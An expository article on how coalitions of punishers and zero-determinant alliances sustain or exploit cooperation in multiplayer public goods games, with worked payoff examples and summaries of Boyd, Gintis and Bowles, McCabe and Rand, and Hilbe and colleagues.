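# Joint punishment of free-riders by coalitions in multiplayer evolutionary games

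## Free-riding in groups and why one punisher is not enough

Joint punishment of free-riders happens when several members of a group act together to penalise those who share in a common benefit without contributing to it. In modern states, inspectors and courts deal with free-riders such as fare dodgers and tax evaders. Without such an authority, members have to punish free-riders themselves, and one member acting alone often achieves too little, or loses too much, for punishment to be worthwhile. Economists, biologists and political scientists study when a coalition can do better, where a coalition is a subset of the members who make their punishment, or their whole strategy, depend on acting together. In some recent models, the members are competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI).

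The problem is much older than these models. Sigmund (2007), in *Punish or perish?*, a review of research on punishment and cooperation, cites the economist Mancur Olson, who held that self-interested people will not serve their group's interest unless incentives target them individually. The biologist Garrett Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Sigmund replies to both that somebody has to supply the coercion, and that everyone gains from it whether or not they helped to supply it.

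### The public goods game

Researchers usually pose the problem as a public goods game. Each of n players can contribute an amount c to a pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a number r and divides the result equally among all n players, whether or not they contributed. Since r is between 1 and n, the group as a whole gains from every contribution, but the contributor gets back only a fraction r/n of it.

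In *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when j players contribute, each free-rider receives rjc/n from the pool and each contributor ends with rjc/n − c. A player who switches from free-riding to contributing also raises j by one, so the switch lowers their payoff by c(1 − r/n). With a constant multiplier, this reduction is the same whatever the other players do.

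Suppose five players have 10 units each and the multiplier is 3. If all contribute, the pool of 50 grows to 150 and each player ends with 30. If one player keeps the 10 units instead, the pool of 40 grows to 120, everyone receives 24, and the free-rider ends with 34. The free-rider gains 4 units, as the formula predicts (10 × (1 − 3/5) = 4), and each of the other four players loses 6. Every player could gain 4 units in the same way, but if all five free-ride, each ends with the original 10 instead of 30.

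### One punisher, then two

Peer punishment adds a second stage to the game. After seeing who contributed, each player may give up some payoff to reduce another player's. In this example, a punisher gives up 1 unit to take 3 from a free-rider. Players punished at this rate in a well-known experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*.

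In the example, one punisher reduces the free-rider's payoff from 34 to 31. The free-rider would have received 30 by contributing, so free-riding is still the better choice. Two punishers reduce the payoff to 28, which makes contributing better. In general, if each punisher takes β from the free-rider, deterrence needs a number of punishers m such that mβ > c(1 − r/n). Here 3m must exceed 4, so a single punisher falls short by 1 unit. With a fine of 5, one punisher would be enough. The case for coalitions therefore rests partly on the fact that individuals often cannot hurt a free-rider enough by themselves.

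The two punishers end with 23 units each, while a contributor who did not punish has 24. This contributor is a second-order free-rider, someone who pays into the pool but leaves the cost of punishment to others. Although the difference is only 1 unit, Sigmund points out that a player who wants as much income as possible never punishes. Among such players, a would-be free-rider has nothing to fear, and contributions collapse as before.

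Sigmund recounts that in Fehr and Gächter's experiments, contributions fell from round to round when players could not punish and rose to almost 100 per cent when they could. This happened even when the experimenters formed new groups after every round, so that if a punished free-rider began to contribute, strangers benefited rather than the punisher.

However, average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without it. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) explains that the punisher and the target both lose income, and nobody receives what they lose. In the example, each act of punishment destroys 4 units, so two punishers destroy 8, on top of the 20 that the group lost through the missing contribution. The group recovers this only if the free-rider starts to contribute in later rounds, or if the prospect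 of punishment keeps others contributing. In *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026) varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 participants. The effect of punishment on welfare ranged from a gain of 43 per cent to a loss of 44 per cent. A group therefore needs to ask whether it should want punishment at all before asking who will carry it out.

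Some researchers doubt that second-order free-riding is as general a problem as the one-round calculation suggests. *When Punishment Pays* analyses repeated games among the same players and finds that punishing is in the punisher's own interest under a wide range of conditions typical of laboratory experiments. The five-player example partly supports this. A player who spends 1 unit to turn a free-rider into a contributor earns 30 instead of 24 in every later round. But a lone punisher's fine of 3 leaves free-riding profitable, so a calculating free-rider has no reason to change and the punisher gains nothing for the unit spent. If two players punish, they recover their costs in the next round. The objection therefore holds where punishment is strong enough to work, which in this example requires joint punishment, though each contributor would still prefer that two others did the punishing.

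### How strategies spread

Evolutionary game theory models a population without assuming that players calculate their best move. Each player has a strategy, such as "contribute and punish" or "never contribute", and plays in random groups. Strategies that earn higher payoffs become more common, either because their users leave more offspring or because other players copy them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues use a common copying rule. Player X compares payoffs with a random player Y and adopts Y's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−δ(P_Y − P_X))), where P_X and P_Y are the two payoffs and δ sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If Y earns 4 units more than X, the probability is about 60 per cent when δ is 0.1 and 98 per cent when δ is 1. Players sometimes copy a worse strategy, but higher-earning strategies prevail over time. Players also occasionally switch strategies at random,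 which introduces new strategies into the population.

A rare strategy can invade a population, meaning that it spreads, if its few users earn more than users of the prevailing strategy. A population is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative strategy can invade it. Much of the difficulty with punishment arises because a strategy may resist invasion once nearly everyone uses it but be unable to spread when it is rare.

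In the plain public goods game, free-riding passes both tests. In a very large population, contributing gains the advantage only when r is greater than n. Each contributed unit then returns more than one unit to its giver, so the dilemma no longer exists.

### Why rare punishers fail

A single unconditional punisher, who always contributes and always punishes, does badly in a population of defectors (the usual word in this literature for free-riders). In a group of five, the punisher's 10 units become 30 and everyone receives 6. The punisher then pays 4 units to punish four defectors and ends with 2. The defectors in that group have 13 each even after the fine, because they kept their own 10 and took a share of the punisher's contribution. Defectors in all the other groups have 10, five times the punisher's payoff, so the punisher's strategy soon disappears.

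Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, attribute the difficulty to the number of punishers. When punishers are rare, they do not outnumber their targets, so punishing is costly, and a punisher usually bears the whole cost alone. This disadvantage reverses as punishers become more common. The table gives average payoffs in the five-player game when everyone in a large population is either an unconditional punisher or a defector.

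| Share of punishers in the population | Average payoff of a punisher | Average payoff of a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2 | 10 |
| 25% | 9 | 13 |
| 50% | 16 | 16 |
| 75% | 23 | 19 |
| Almost all | 30 | 22 |

When punishers are common, they seldom meet a defector and spend almost nothing on punishment, while a rare defector loses 12 units to four fines. A population made up entirely of punishers or entirely of defectors is therefore stable against the other strategy in the table. Punishers take over when they make up more than half of the population and decline when they make up less.

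*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (Wang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2024) gives the general formula for this tipping point. Punishers must make up more than [c(1 − r/n) + kα] / [k(α + β)] of the population, where α is the cost of punishing one defector, β is the fine and k = n − 1 is the number of co-players. With the numbers above, this is (4 + 4)/(4 × 4), or one half. A fine of 9 lowers the threshold to 20 per cent and a fine of 30 to about 6 per cent, but no fine lowers it to zero, so a population of defectors remains stable however severe the punishment. Even if punishing cost nothing, punishers would need to make up more than a third of the population, because they would still carry the net cost of contributing.

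These results assume that any player may meet any other. When players interact only with fixed neighbours in a network, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki find that a large enough fine makes a population of defectors unstable. With the five-player numbers, the fine would have to exceed about 12.3 units, roughly four times the fine in the example, and the derivation assumes that payoffs influence copying only weakly. Sigmund describes another case, in which players may opt out of the joint project. Costly punishment can then emerge, provided that a group of two or more cooperators does better than the players who stay out. Neither result applies to a group in which everyone interacts with everyone and nobody can opt out.

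Sigmund writes that punishers "cannot invade; and they can be invaded." As long as nobody defects, a contributor who would never punish (a second-order free-rider) earns exactly as much as a punisher, so second-order free-riders can become more common by chance. When a few defectors appear, punishers give up some payoff to fine them and second-order free-riders do not, so the second-order free-riders earn slightly more. In the five-player game, defection becomes profitable again once punishers fall below a third of the population, because a defector then expects fewer than 4 units in fines. Defectors can then displace both punishers and second-order free-riders.

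Punishing the second-order free-riders too only moves the problem up a level, because somebody must sacrifice some of their own payoff to do it, and others can again leave it to them. Sigmund noted in 2007 that experiments had found no evidence that people punish in this way.

### What acting together can change

A coalition can change how large the penalty is, how much each punisher loses by imposing it, and how certain it is. In the five-player game, one punisher's fine is too small to deter free-riding, but a second punisher increases it enough to make contributing the better choice.

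Punishing as a group may lower the cost to each punisher because members can share it. If taking 4 units from a free-rider costs about 1.33 units, four contributors who share that equally each lose about a third of a unit. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles also argue that a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt any of the punishers, so the total cost of punishing one free-rider falls as the number of punishers rises. This effect is called increasing returns to punishment. It is plausible for a physical confrontation but much less obvious for other kinds of sanction, so each application needs its own justification for assuming it.

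The certainty of punishment matters to both free-riders and punishers. Suppose that each of the four contributors independently punishes with a probability of 30 per cent. The free-rider expects to lose 3.6 units, less than the 4 gained, so free-riding is profitable on average. In 41 per cent of cases exactly one contributor punishes, and the unit that player spends is wasted. Players avoid this waste if they first find out how many others are willing to punish, and punish only when there are enough of them. They also avoid the disadvantage of being rare punishers, because they don't punish while they are few. Players can also make punishment certain by paying into a common fund before the game, so that the money is available before anyone free-rides.

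The example does not determine which contributors join the coalition. Two punishers are enough and four contributors are available, so each contributor would rather be one of the two who stay out and end with 24 than one of the two who punish and end with 23. The second-order free-rider problem has therefore shifted from punishing to joining. But a player whose absence would leave the coalition too small to act can no longer rely on others to punish, and so has a reason to join that a superfluous member lacks. How a coalition forms, and whether it holds, depends largely on how many of its members are needed for it to act.

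Coalition members may differ in how much payoff they lose by punishing and in how exposed they are to revenge. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites earlier findings that cooperators become less willing to punish when their targets can retaliate, and that cooperation then breaks down. A coalition that nominally splits its losses evenly may still leave one member to face the retaliation.

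Two players who can take 6 units from a free-rider can also take 6 units from a contributor. Punishing contributors is called antisocial punishment, and experiments with sixteen participant pools, cited in the same paper, found it to be widespread. Antisocial punishers also face second-order free-riding. In the spatial model of *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), defectors who leave the punishing of contributors to other defectors end up forming a protective layer around the cooperators who punish. A coalition of antisocial punishers that shared its costs well would lose that weakness, so the value of a device that makes joint punishment less costly and more certain depends on the rule that decides whom the coalition punishes.

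## Punishing only when enough others will join

In Boyd, Gintis and Bowles's model of coordinated punishment, players who are willing to punish first signal this to one another, and they punish only if enough others have signalled too. This lets rare punishers avoid punishing a whole group of free-riders alone. Each player requires a threshold of τ other willing punishers, so the smallest coalition that acts has τ + 1 members.

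Models of coordinated punishment draw on anthropologists' reports that people in small societies use gossip and other communication to prepare a punishment, consider whether it is likely to work, and hold back unless most of the group regards it as legitimate. In earlier models and most experiments, each player punished without coordinating with the others.

### Signal, contribute, punish

A large population forms groups of 18 at random. After each period a group continues with probability 1 − 1/T, so it lasts T = 25 periods on average. When it ends, its members return to the population and join new groups. Each individual inherits one of two strategies, punisher or nonpunisher, and reproduces in proportion to its payoff. Both types choose whether to contribute or free-ride based on whether they expect punishment, not on an inherited tendency.

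The first period has three stages:

1. Each punisher pays a cost q to signal a willingness to punish. Nonpunishers do not signal.
2. Each punisher counts the signals. If at least τ other members signalled, the punisher contributes, which costs c and gives every member of the group b/n. If fewer did, the punisher free-rides. Nonpunishers free-ride in either case, because they do not respond to threats that nobody has yet carried out.
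3. If there were enough signals, the punishers fine everyone who did not contribute. Each target loses p, and each of the n_p punishers pays k/n_p^a per target.

Later periods have no signalling stage. Players of both types contribute if the punishers fined the last free-rider, and punishers continue to punish as long as at least τ others joined in the last time. Each player still fails to contribute with probability e, either by mistake or because contributing happens to be too great a burden for that player. A group of 18 therefore has about two free-riders in every period, and punishing them keeps reducing the punishers' payoffs.

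| Symbol | Meaning | Benchmark value |
|---|---|---|
| n | group size | 18 |
| c | cost of contributing | 0.01 |
| b | total benefit of one contribution | 0.02 or 0.04 (2c or 4c) |
| q | cost of signalling | 0.015 |
| p | fine | 0.015 |
| k | cost of fining one target alone | 0.015 |
| a | how fast the cost to each punisher falls with numbers | 2 |
| e | probability of failing to contribute | 0.1 |
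| T | expected number of periods | 25 |

In the notation of the public goods game, b = rc, so b = 2c corresponds to a multiplier of 2. A free-rider then saves c − b/n, or about 0.0089, which is less than the fine of 0.015. One punisher can therefore deter free-riding here, whereas the five-player example needed two. Additional punishers do not raise the fine, but they reduce the total cost of fining one free-rider from 0.015 for a single punisher to 0.0075 for two and 0.00375 for four. A coalition thus gives a free-rider no stronger incentive than an individual does, but its lower costs let it keep punishing.

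### What a coalition of the minimum size earns

In a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where b = 2c and τ = 3, the four punishers each contribute with probability 0.9 in the first period, which brings every member 0.004. Each punisher spends 0.009 on contributing and expects to lose 0.0015 in fines for its own lapses. Each also spends 0.0134 on fining the 14 nonpunishers and the occasional punisher who lapses, and 0.015 on the signal. Each punisher therefore ends the first period with a net loss of 0.035.

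From the second period on, the nonpunishers contribute as well. Each punisher then receives 0.018 per period and loses 0.009 by contributing, 0.0015 in fines and 0.0016 by punishing the lapses of the other 17 members. The net gain of 0.0059 per period adds up to 0.142 over 24 further periods, so each punisher finishes 0.107 ahead overall.

The next table repeats the calculation for coalitions of one to four. Its figures are simplified estimates from the published parameter values, not Boyd and colleagues' own output. They are based on expected values throughout and a fixed lifetime of 25 periods for every group.

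| Punishers (τ + 1) | First period | Each later period | All 25 periods | Smallest b that would cover the costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.278 | −0.0165 | −0.67 | 5.1c |
| 2 | −0.084 | +0.0011 | −0.06 | 2.3c |
| 3 | −0.048 | +0.0047 | +0.06 | 1.7c |
| 4 | −0.035 | +0.0059 | +0.11 | 1.5c |

A lone punisher loses in every period. It gives up 0.255 at the start to fine 17 free-riders. In each later period, it gives up 0.0255 to fine lapses and gains only 0.009 from cooperation. Two punishers gain a little in each later period, but they would need about 75 periods to recover their first-period loss, and the group lasts 25. Four punishers recover theirs in six. How long the members expect to stay together therefore matters a good deal, because a coalition bears most of the burden of punishment at the start and benefits later.

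Boyd and colleagues call it the "Lone Ranger" condition when a project is so productive that one punisher can recover the cost of disciplining everybody. They assume that this condition does not hold. On the simplified figures, the condition would require a multiplier above 5.

### Why punishers gain only where the group needs them

If one of the four punishers in this group had been a nonpunisher, the other three would each have counted two other signals, one short of the threshold. Nobody would have contributed or punished, and everyone would have earned nothing. Being a punisher in this group is therefore worth the full 0.107.

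If the same four punishers each require only two others to join, and nothing else changes, each still earns 0.107. But if one of them were a nonpunisher, the other three would still punish. The nonpunisher would be fined once in the first period, contribute from then on like everyone else, and finish with 0.168. This player therefore earns 0.061 less by punishing than by leaving it to the others.

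In groups with too few punishers, each punisher loses 0.015 by signaling and gains nothing. So punishers do better than nonpunishers only in groups with exactly τ + 1 punishers, which Boyd and colleagues call threshold groups. Their gains there have to cover their losses in all the other groups.

This explains why three punishers are not enough at b = 2c, even though they finish 0.06 ahead in the table. Boyd and colleagues find that no population with punishers is stable when τ is below 3. With τ = 2, the gain in a group with exactly three punishers is about the same size as the loss in a group with one more than it needs, and a large share of the remaining groups have too few.

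When a coalition has only the minimum number of punishers, its members have a stronger reason to keep an agreement to punish than they would to keep an agreement to contribute. If one punisher backs out, the coalition falls below the threshold and all cooperation in the group ends. A single contributor is never decisive in this way, since one contribution hardly changes what the group produces. Someone who breaks a promise to contribute saves 0.01 and loses only a personal share of 0.0011.

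### Two stable outcomes

When group members are unrelated, a population without punishers is stable for every threshold τ above zero. A mixture of punishers and nonpunishers is also stable if τ is high enough. This mixture exists for τ ≥ 3 when b = 2c, and for τ ≥ 1 when b = 4c.

The mixture is stable because the share of threshold groups rises and then falls as punishers become more common. When punishers are rare, most of them are in groups that cannot act. As they become more common, more groups reach the threshold exactly, and once punishers gain more in those groups than they lose elsewhere, they spread without further help. Eventually many groups have more punishers than they need, so the advantage disappears and the share of punishers stops growing.

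For τ = 3 and b = 2c, the simplified calculation puts the tipping point at about 9 per cent punishers and the stable mixture at about 23 per cent. In the five-player example with unconditional punishers, the tipping point was 50 per cent. The two games differ in other ways too, so coordination does not explain the whole difference in tipping points, but it does explain why punishers settle at a minority. Unconditional punishers take over the entire population, and contributors who do not punish can then gradually replace them.

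At the stable mixture, punishers and nonpunishers earn the same on average, so punishing is not a sacrifice. Wherever the mixture exists, average payoffs are higher than in a population without punishers. Within the model, this answers the worry that punishment destroys more than it creates. Boyd and colleagues report that with a threshold of four punishers in a group of 18, groups obtain about two thirds of the largest gain possible with higher thresholds.

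They do not obtain more because many groups have too few punishers to act. With 23 per cent punishers in the population, about 63 per cent of randomly formed groups have at least four. In the others, the punishers see too few signals and free-ride like everyone else. Higher thresholds lead to mixtures with more punishers, but they also raise the tipping point, so a population is less likely to reach those mixtures when punishers start out rare.

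### How rare punishers get started

In randomly formed groups, a rare punisher is nearly always the only one. With a threshold of 1 or more, such a player signals, finds no other punishers and loses 0.015. A player who punished alone would lose 0.67, about 45 times as much. Coordination removes almost all of the disadvantage of being rare, but the remaining loss from signaling is enough to stop punishers from spreading.

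To overcome this problem, Boyd and colleagues drop the assumption that groups form at random. They set the average relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foraging groups. (First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125.) Players then meet others with their own strategy more often than they would by chance, so even when punishers are rare, one sometimes ends up in a group with several others.

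At b = 4c, this is enough for punishers with thresholds from 1 to 3 to invade a population that has none, and the mixture is the only outcome. Punishers with higher thresholds still spread only if they are common enough at the start. At b = 2c, punishers cannot invade at any threshold. The claim in the paper's title, that coordinated punishment can proliferate when rare, therefore depends on related group members, a productive project and a low threshold as well as on coordination.

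The two-thirds figure comes from a different setting, with unrelated members and b = 2c, where punishers cannot invade. The two results together therefore do not show that rare punishers spread and then produce two thirds of the possible gain.

Boyd and colleagues add that punishers can also invade when groups have 72 members, and at lower relatedness, if the benefit of contributing is somewhat higher relative to its cost. But they find no process that raises the threshold over time. Players who insist on more partners cannot invade a population whose punishers insist on fewer, so a population that starts with small coalitions keeps them, even if larger ones would make everyone better off.

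### Liars and the price of a signal

Coordination works only if signals are informative. Boyd and colleagues test this by adding a third strategy, the liar, who signals, contributes in the first period to avoid the fine, and then does not punish. Liars could harm punishers. If three punishers with τ = 3 share a group with one liar, each punisher counts three other signals and punishes, but only three players share the cost. With the simplified figures, each punisher loses about 0.045 in that period, three times what they would have lost with an accurate count. Each then sees that only two others punished, and the coalition dissolves.

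Liars do not spread, because the signal costs more than a liar can recover. A liar can do better than a nonpunisher only in the first period, since the two earn the same after that. In a group with plenty of punishers, the liar avoids 0.0135 in expected fines but loses a net 0.008 by contributing, leaving a gain of 0.0055, which is less than the signal's cost of 0.015. In a group with too few punishers, no one would be fined anyway, so the liar gains nothing from the signal. Boyd and colleagues derive the lowest signalling cost that keeps liars out, and their benchmark cost meets that minimum in every case they report.

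The signal has to be costly enough to deter liars, but every increase in its cost makes it harder for rare punishers to spread. If signalling were free, a lone punisher would lose nothing by offering to punish, and the barrier that keeps rare punishers out would disappear. But liars would then do better than nonpunishers, and the number of signals would no longer show how many players were going to punish.

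Such a signal also commits a player only weakly, because the player does not recover the 0.015 by punishing or lose anything more by failing to punish. In a group with τ = 3 and five punishers, one who has already signalled could save about 0.033 over the life of the group by leaving the punishing to the other four. Evolution removes players who consistently do this, because over many groups they earn less than players who never signal. That does not restrain a player who decides afresh in each group. For calculating players, a deposit that they lose by not punishing would be a firmer guarantee.

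The model may also make signalling look more necessary than it is. Boyd and colleagues describe their assumptions as a worst case, since members of a new group know nothing about one another. In a lasting group, most members have seen how most others behaved, and only newcomers are unknown. The fieldwork that inspired the model also suggests that signalling may be less necessary. Gossip takes little effort, so if people organise punishment through it, their record with one another probably keeps them honest, rather than the effort of sending the message.

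### Contributors who leave punishment to others

Nonpunishers in this model free-ride until someone fines them. To include a more strategic second-order free-rider, Boyd and colleagues add contingent cooperators, who contribute from the first period if at least τ + 1 members have signalled, but never signal or punish. Because they avoid the first fine, they earn more than nonpunishers and replace them completely.

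Contingent cooperators do not replace the punishers. A group with exactly τ + 1 punishers still needs all of them in order to punish, whether its other members are stubborn free-riders or willing contributors. If contingent cooperators become too common, a larger share of the groups that can punish have only this minimum number of punishers, and punishing becomes the better strategy again. The population settles at a mixture of punishers and contingent cooperators, with about as many punishers as before, and no other kind of second-order free-rider can invade it.

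Contingent cooperators even reduce the punishers' losses. On the simplified figures, four punishers each lose 0.035 in the first period when grouped with 14 nonpunishers, but only 0.009 when grouped with 14 contingent cooperators, because they then have almost nobody to punish.

So most members still let others do the punishing (the second-order free-rider problem), but this does not make cooperation collapse. However, if a shock reduces the share of punishers below the tipping point, too few groups reach the threshold and the remaining punishers die out.

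### How much depends on increasing returns

With a = 2, doubling the number of punishers cuts each punisher's cost to a quarter. Cost sharing alone would halve it, and increasing returns halve it again.

Setting a = 1 leaves only the cost sharing, so fining one free-rider costs 0.015 in total however many punishers take part. Boyd and colleagues report that punishers must then be much more common for punishment to be stable, and conclude that increasing returns are crucial. The simplified calculation is consistent with this for b = 2c. Four punishers in a threshold group now finish 0.05 behind instead of 0.11 ahead, five almost break even, and six finish 0.03 ahead.

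The conclusion is weaker for more productive projects. At b = 4c, even two punishers who share a constant cost would finish 0.16 ahead in a threshold group. A coalition can therefore come out ahead without increasing returns if its members gain enough from cooperation. This does not show that punishers could invade when rare, because they would still have to make up for their losses in groups where they signal but too few others join.

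Some sanctions do not let punishers share the loss from punishing. If members punish a free-rider by refusing to trade, each gives up its own trade, and having more partners need not reduce that loss. This corresponds to a = 0, which is outside the range that Boyd and colleagues discuss. At b = 2c, each punisher would lose 0.018 in every later period, regardless of the coalition's size. Extra members might still increase the harm to the target, but the model does not capture this because it holds the fine constant.

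Evidence is mixed for the assumption that punishing together greatly reduces the cost to each punisher. At a = 2, each of four punishers bears only a sixteenth of the cost of punishing alone. *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly* (2012) draws on ethnographic studies of small societies without formal coercive institutions, where disciplining free-riders was essential to cooperation and often costly to the punisher. This supports the idea that punishment matters and that people do it together, but it suggests that acting together does not always make the cost negligible.

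The cost of punishing alone matters just as much, because it determines whether anyone needs a coalition. Boyd and colleagues set this cost, k, equal to the fine, whereas in many experiments a punisher pays a third of what the target loses. If k were a third as large, a lone punisher in their model would break even at b = 2.4c instead of 5.1c, and would finish about 0.34 ahead at b = 4c.

The simulations in *When Punishment Pays* support this in a different model. They use the ratio of one to three, and free-riders change their behaviour after being punished. Punishing and cooperative strategies both spread from zero without any coordination. Across ten runs, cooperation settled at about 94 per cent, and about half of the population punished. Coordinated punishment is therefore only one solution to the problem of rare punishers, and it matters most where an individual loses a lot by punishing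 and the group contains many free-riders.

### When defectors can punish together too

In the models above, punishers can coordinate to fine free-riders, but free-riders never fine anybody. McCabe and Rand (2014), in *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators*, object that this restriction produces the result. In their model, defectors can also coordinate to punish contributors. Prosocial punishers, who fine free-riders, can still invade a population of defectors who do not punish, but they cannot invade one whose defectors practise coordinated antisocial punishment. McCabe and Rand conclude that punishment gives cooperators no competitive advantage once both sides can use it, and they question whether coordinated punishment played a central part in human evolution.

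With the parameter values of Boyd and colleagues, this can happen in a group of four prosocial and 14 antisocial punishers when both sides have enough signals to act. A player who contributes loses 0.015 to antisocial punishment, and a player who does not contribute loses 0.015 to prosocial punishment. These losses cancel, so free-riding is again better by 0.0089, as it is when nobody punishes. The four prosocial punishers give up some of their own payoff to punish 14 people and get no cooperation in return.

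Increasing returns then put the four prosocial punishers at a disadvantage against the 14 antisocial punishers. Each of the four loses about 0.0009 by punishing each target, while each of the 14 loses about 0.00008, a twelfth as much. In the first period the prosocial punishers lose about 0.048 each and the antisocial punishers about 0.026. Boyd and colleagues defend increasing returns by pointing to a target who faces several punishers alone. But when a coalition of four first acts, the group contains 14 free-riders, and each is outnumbered only as long as they do not help one another.

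The objection could be limited by the fact that antisocial punishers have nobody to punish in a population where nobody contributes. If signalling lowers their payoff by the same 0.015, they do worse than defectors who neither signal nor punish, and those plain defectors will replace them. Prosocial punishers could then invade the plain defectors under the conditions already described. The objection is strongest where defectors can organise without lowering their payoff until a contributor appears, for example because they already know one another.

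An established mixture of prosocial punishers and nonpunishers also has some protection against antisocial punishers. When antisocial punishers are rare, they seldom find enough partners in randomly formed groups, so signaling lowers their payoffs and achieves nothing. If each kind of coalition can keep the other out once it is common, the outcome depends on which becomes common first. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) allows every possible strategy and likewise finds that coordinated antisocial punishment can undermine cooperation, though not under all conditions.

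Boyd and colleagues mention that players in experiments sometimes punish contributors, and give this as one reason why punishment can lower average payoffs. But their model excludes such punishment, since its only two basic strategies are to punish free-riders and not to punish at all. The best defence of that choice is the ethnographic claim that people wait to punish until most of the group considers it legitimate. A majority that benefits from contributions would be unlikely to approve of punishing contributors.

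But the model has no such majority rule. The coalitions that invade when rare consist of two to four members out of 18, and they act on a count of signals without asking the other members for approval. If four players who agree among themselves can fine the other 14, so can four players with the opposite aim. Requiring majority approval would block both coalitions at the start, including the one that Boyd and colleagues rely on to begin cooperation.

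## Alliances that tie outsiders' payoffs to their own

In the models so far, punishers give up some of their own payoff to reduce a free-rider's. Players who interact over many rounds can also punish by contributing less, but in a large group one player who does this barely affects anyone. *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas* (Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues, 2014) works out how much more several players can achieve if they commit to the same rule for when to contribute.

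These alliances use zero-determinant (ZD) strategies, which the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 for two-player games. A player with a ZD strategy fixes a linear relation between their own average payoff and that of the other players, whatever the others do. In a game with n players, a ZD alliance is a group of n_A players who all use the same ZD strategy against the n − n_A outsiders.

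In a public goods game with 20 players, a multiplier of 4 and a contribution of 1 unit, repeated for many rounds, each player's net gain per round is 3 units if everyone contributes and zero if nobody does. A single free-rider among 19 contributors gains 3.8 units.

### A player who matches the others

The simplest ZD strategy for this game is proportional Tit-for-Tat. If j of the other n − 1 players contributed in the last round, a player using it contributes in the next one with probability j/(n − 1). For example, if 12 of the 19 others contributed, that probability is 63 per cent.

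Over many rounds, this player contributes as often as the others do on average. Everyone receives the same share of the pool, so payoffs differ only because some players contribute more often than others. The player's average payoff therefore equals the average payoff of the other 19, even if some of them never contribute.

A result by the mathematician Ethan Akin, known as Akin's lemma, extends this reasoning to other strategies. It takes three steps:

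1. Let q(m) be the probability that the player contributes in round m. Over M rounds, the changes in q add up to its last value minus its first. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the average change per round is at most 1/M in size and tends to zero in a long game.
2. The player's strategy determines the change in each round. If p is the probability of contributing next, the change is p − 1 when the player has just contributed and p when the player has not.
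3. In a long game, these changes therefore average zero, whatever the other players do.

The player can now choose each p so that, after every possible outcome of a round, the change equals

φ[s·π_own + (1 − s)·l − π_others],

where π_own is the player's payoff in that round, π_others is the average payoff of the other players, and φ is a positive number. Since the changes average zero, so does the expression in brackets, and the long-run payoffs satisfy

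π_others = s·π_own + (1 − s)·l.

The slope s is how much the others' average payoff rises when the player's own rises by one unit. The baseline l is the payoff everyone receives if the whole group uses the same strategy with a slope below 1. The number φ affects only how quickly the averages settle. Proportional Tit-for-Tat has s = 1 and φ = 1/c, and after M rounds the player's average payoff differs from the others' by at most c/M. In a game of 100 rounds, that is a hundredth of a contribution per round.

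Hilbe and colleagues distinguish four kinds of ZD strategy. The table shows a single player's probability of contributing in the 20-player game under three of them, with a slope of 0.8 for the extortionate and generous strategies.

| Strategy | Slope and baseline | After everyone contributed | After 10 of the 19 others contributed and the player did not | After nobody contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
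| Fair (proportional Tit-for-Tat) | s = 1 | 100% | 53% | 0% |
| Extortionate | 0 < s < 1, l = 0 | 40% | 13% | 0% |
| Generous | 0 < s < 1, l = rc − c | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| Equalizing | s = 0 | impossible for one player | impossible for one player | impossible for one player |

An extortionate player contributes less than the others and earns more. With a slope s of 0.8, the others earn 0.8 units for every unit the extortioner earns, so the extortion factor, 1/s, is 1.25. A generous player earns less than the others whenever the group falls short of full cooperation. An equalizing player would fix the others' average payoff at l. In a group of 20 with a multiplier of 4, that would require probabilities below 0 or above 1, so one player cannot do it alone.

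### How power grows with size

When n_A players use the same ZD strategy, each of them enforces the relation against all their co-players, including the other allies. Adding up the n_A equations and rearranging them gives

π_outsiders = s_A·π_allies + (1 − s_A)·l,

where s_A = [s(n − 1) − (n_A − 1)]/(n − n_A) is the slope of the alliance as a whole. For a single player, s_A equals s.

The same individual rule produces more unequal payoffs when a larger alliance uses it. If one player is extortionate with a slope of 0.8, the others earn 80 per cent as much as that player. If eight players use this rule, the outsiders earn 68 per cent as much as the allies, and the figure falls to 24 per cent with fifteen. A fair alliance stays fair at every size, since s = 1 always gives s_A = 1. The enforced payoff relation holds even if the outsiders coordinate. The allies gain no further power by using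 different ZD strategies, because they could enforce any resulting relation with a common strategy.

An extortionate alliance of n_A players in an n-player public goods game with multiplier r needs a slope of at least 1 − n/(r(n − n_A)). With 20 players and a multiplier of 4, the largest extortion factor is about 1.36 for one player, 1.71 for eight and 2.67 for twelve. It has no upper limit once the alliance's share of the group reaches (r − 1)/r, which is fifteen players in this example. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game*, which derives the single-player case independently, also finds that a ZD player has less control when there are more participants or a larger multiplier.

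An alliance reaches the maximum by never contributing, so these figures don't measure how hard it can press outsiders to contribute. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) list unconditional defection as a ZD strategy with a baseline of 0, and its slope is the lowest an extortioner can have. If eight allies never contribute and all twelve outsiders do, everyone receives 2.4 from the pool. The outsiders are left with 1.4 after paying their contributions, so each ally earns 2.4/1.4, or about 1.71, times as much as each outsider.

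When an alliance of the critical size, fifteen players, never contributes, five contributing outsiders each get back exactly the 1 unit they contributed. The outsiders can then no longer gain by cooperating among themselves, so the allies can hold them at zero. The extortion factor therefore shows how unequal the payoffs can become, but not how much an outsider gains by contributing, and an alliance that never contributes gives outsiders no reward for doing so.

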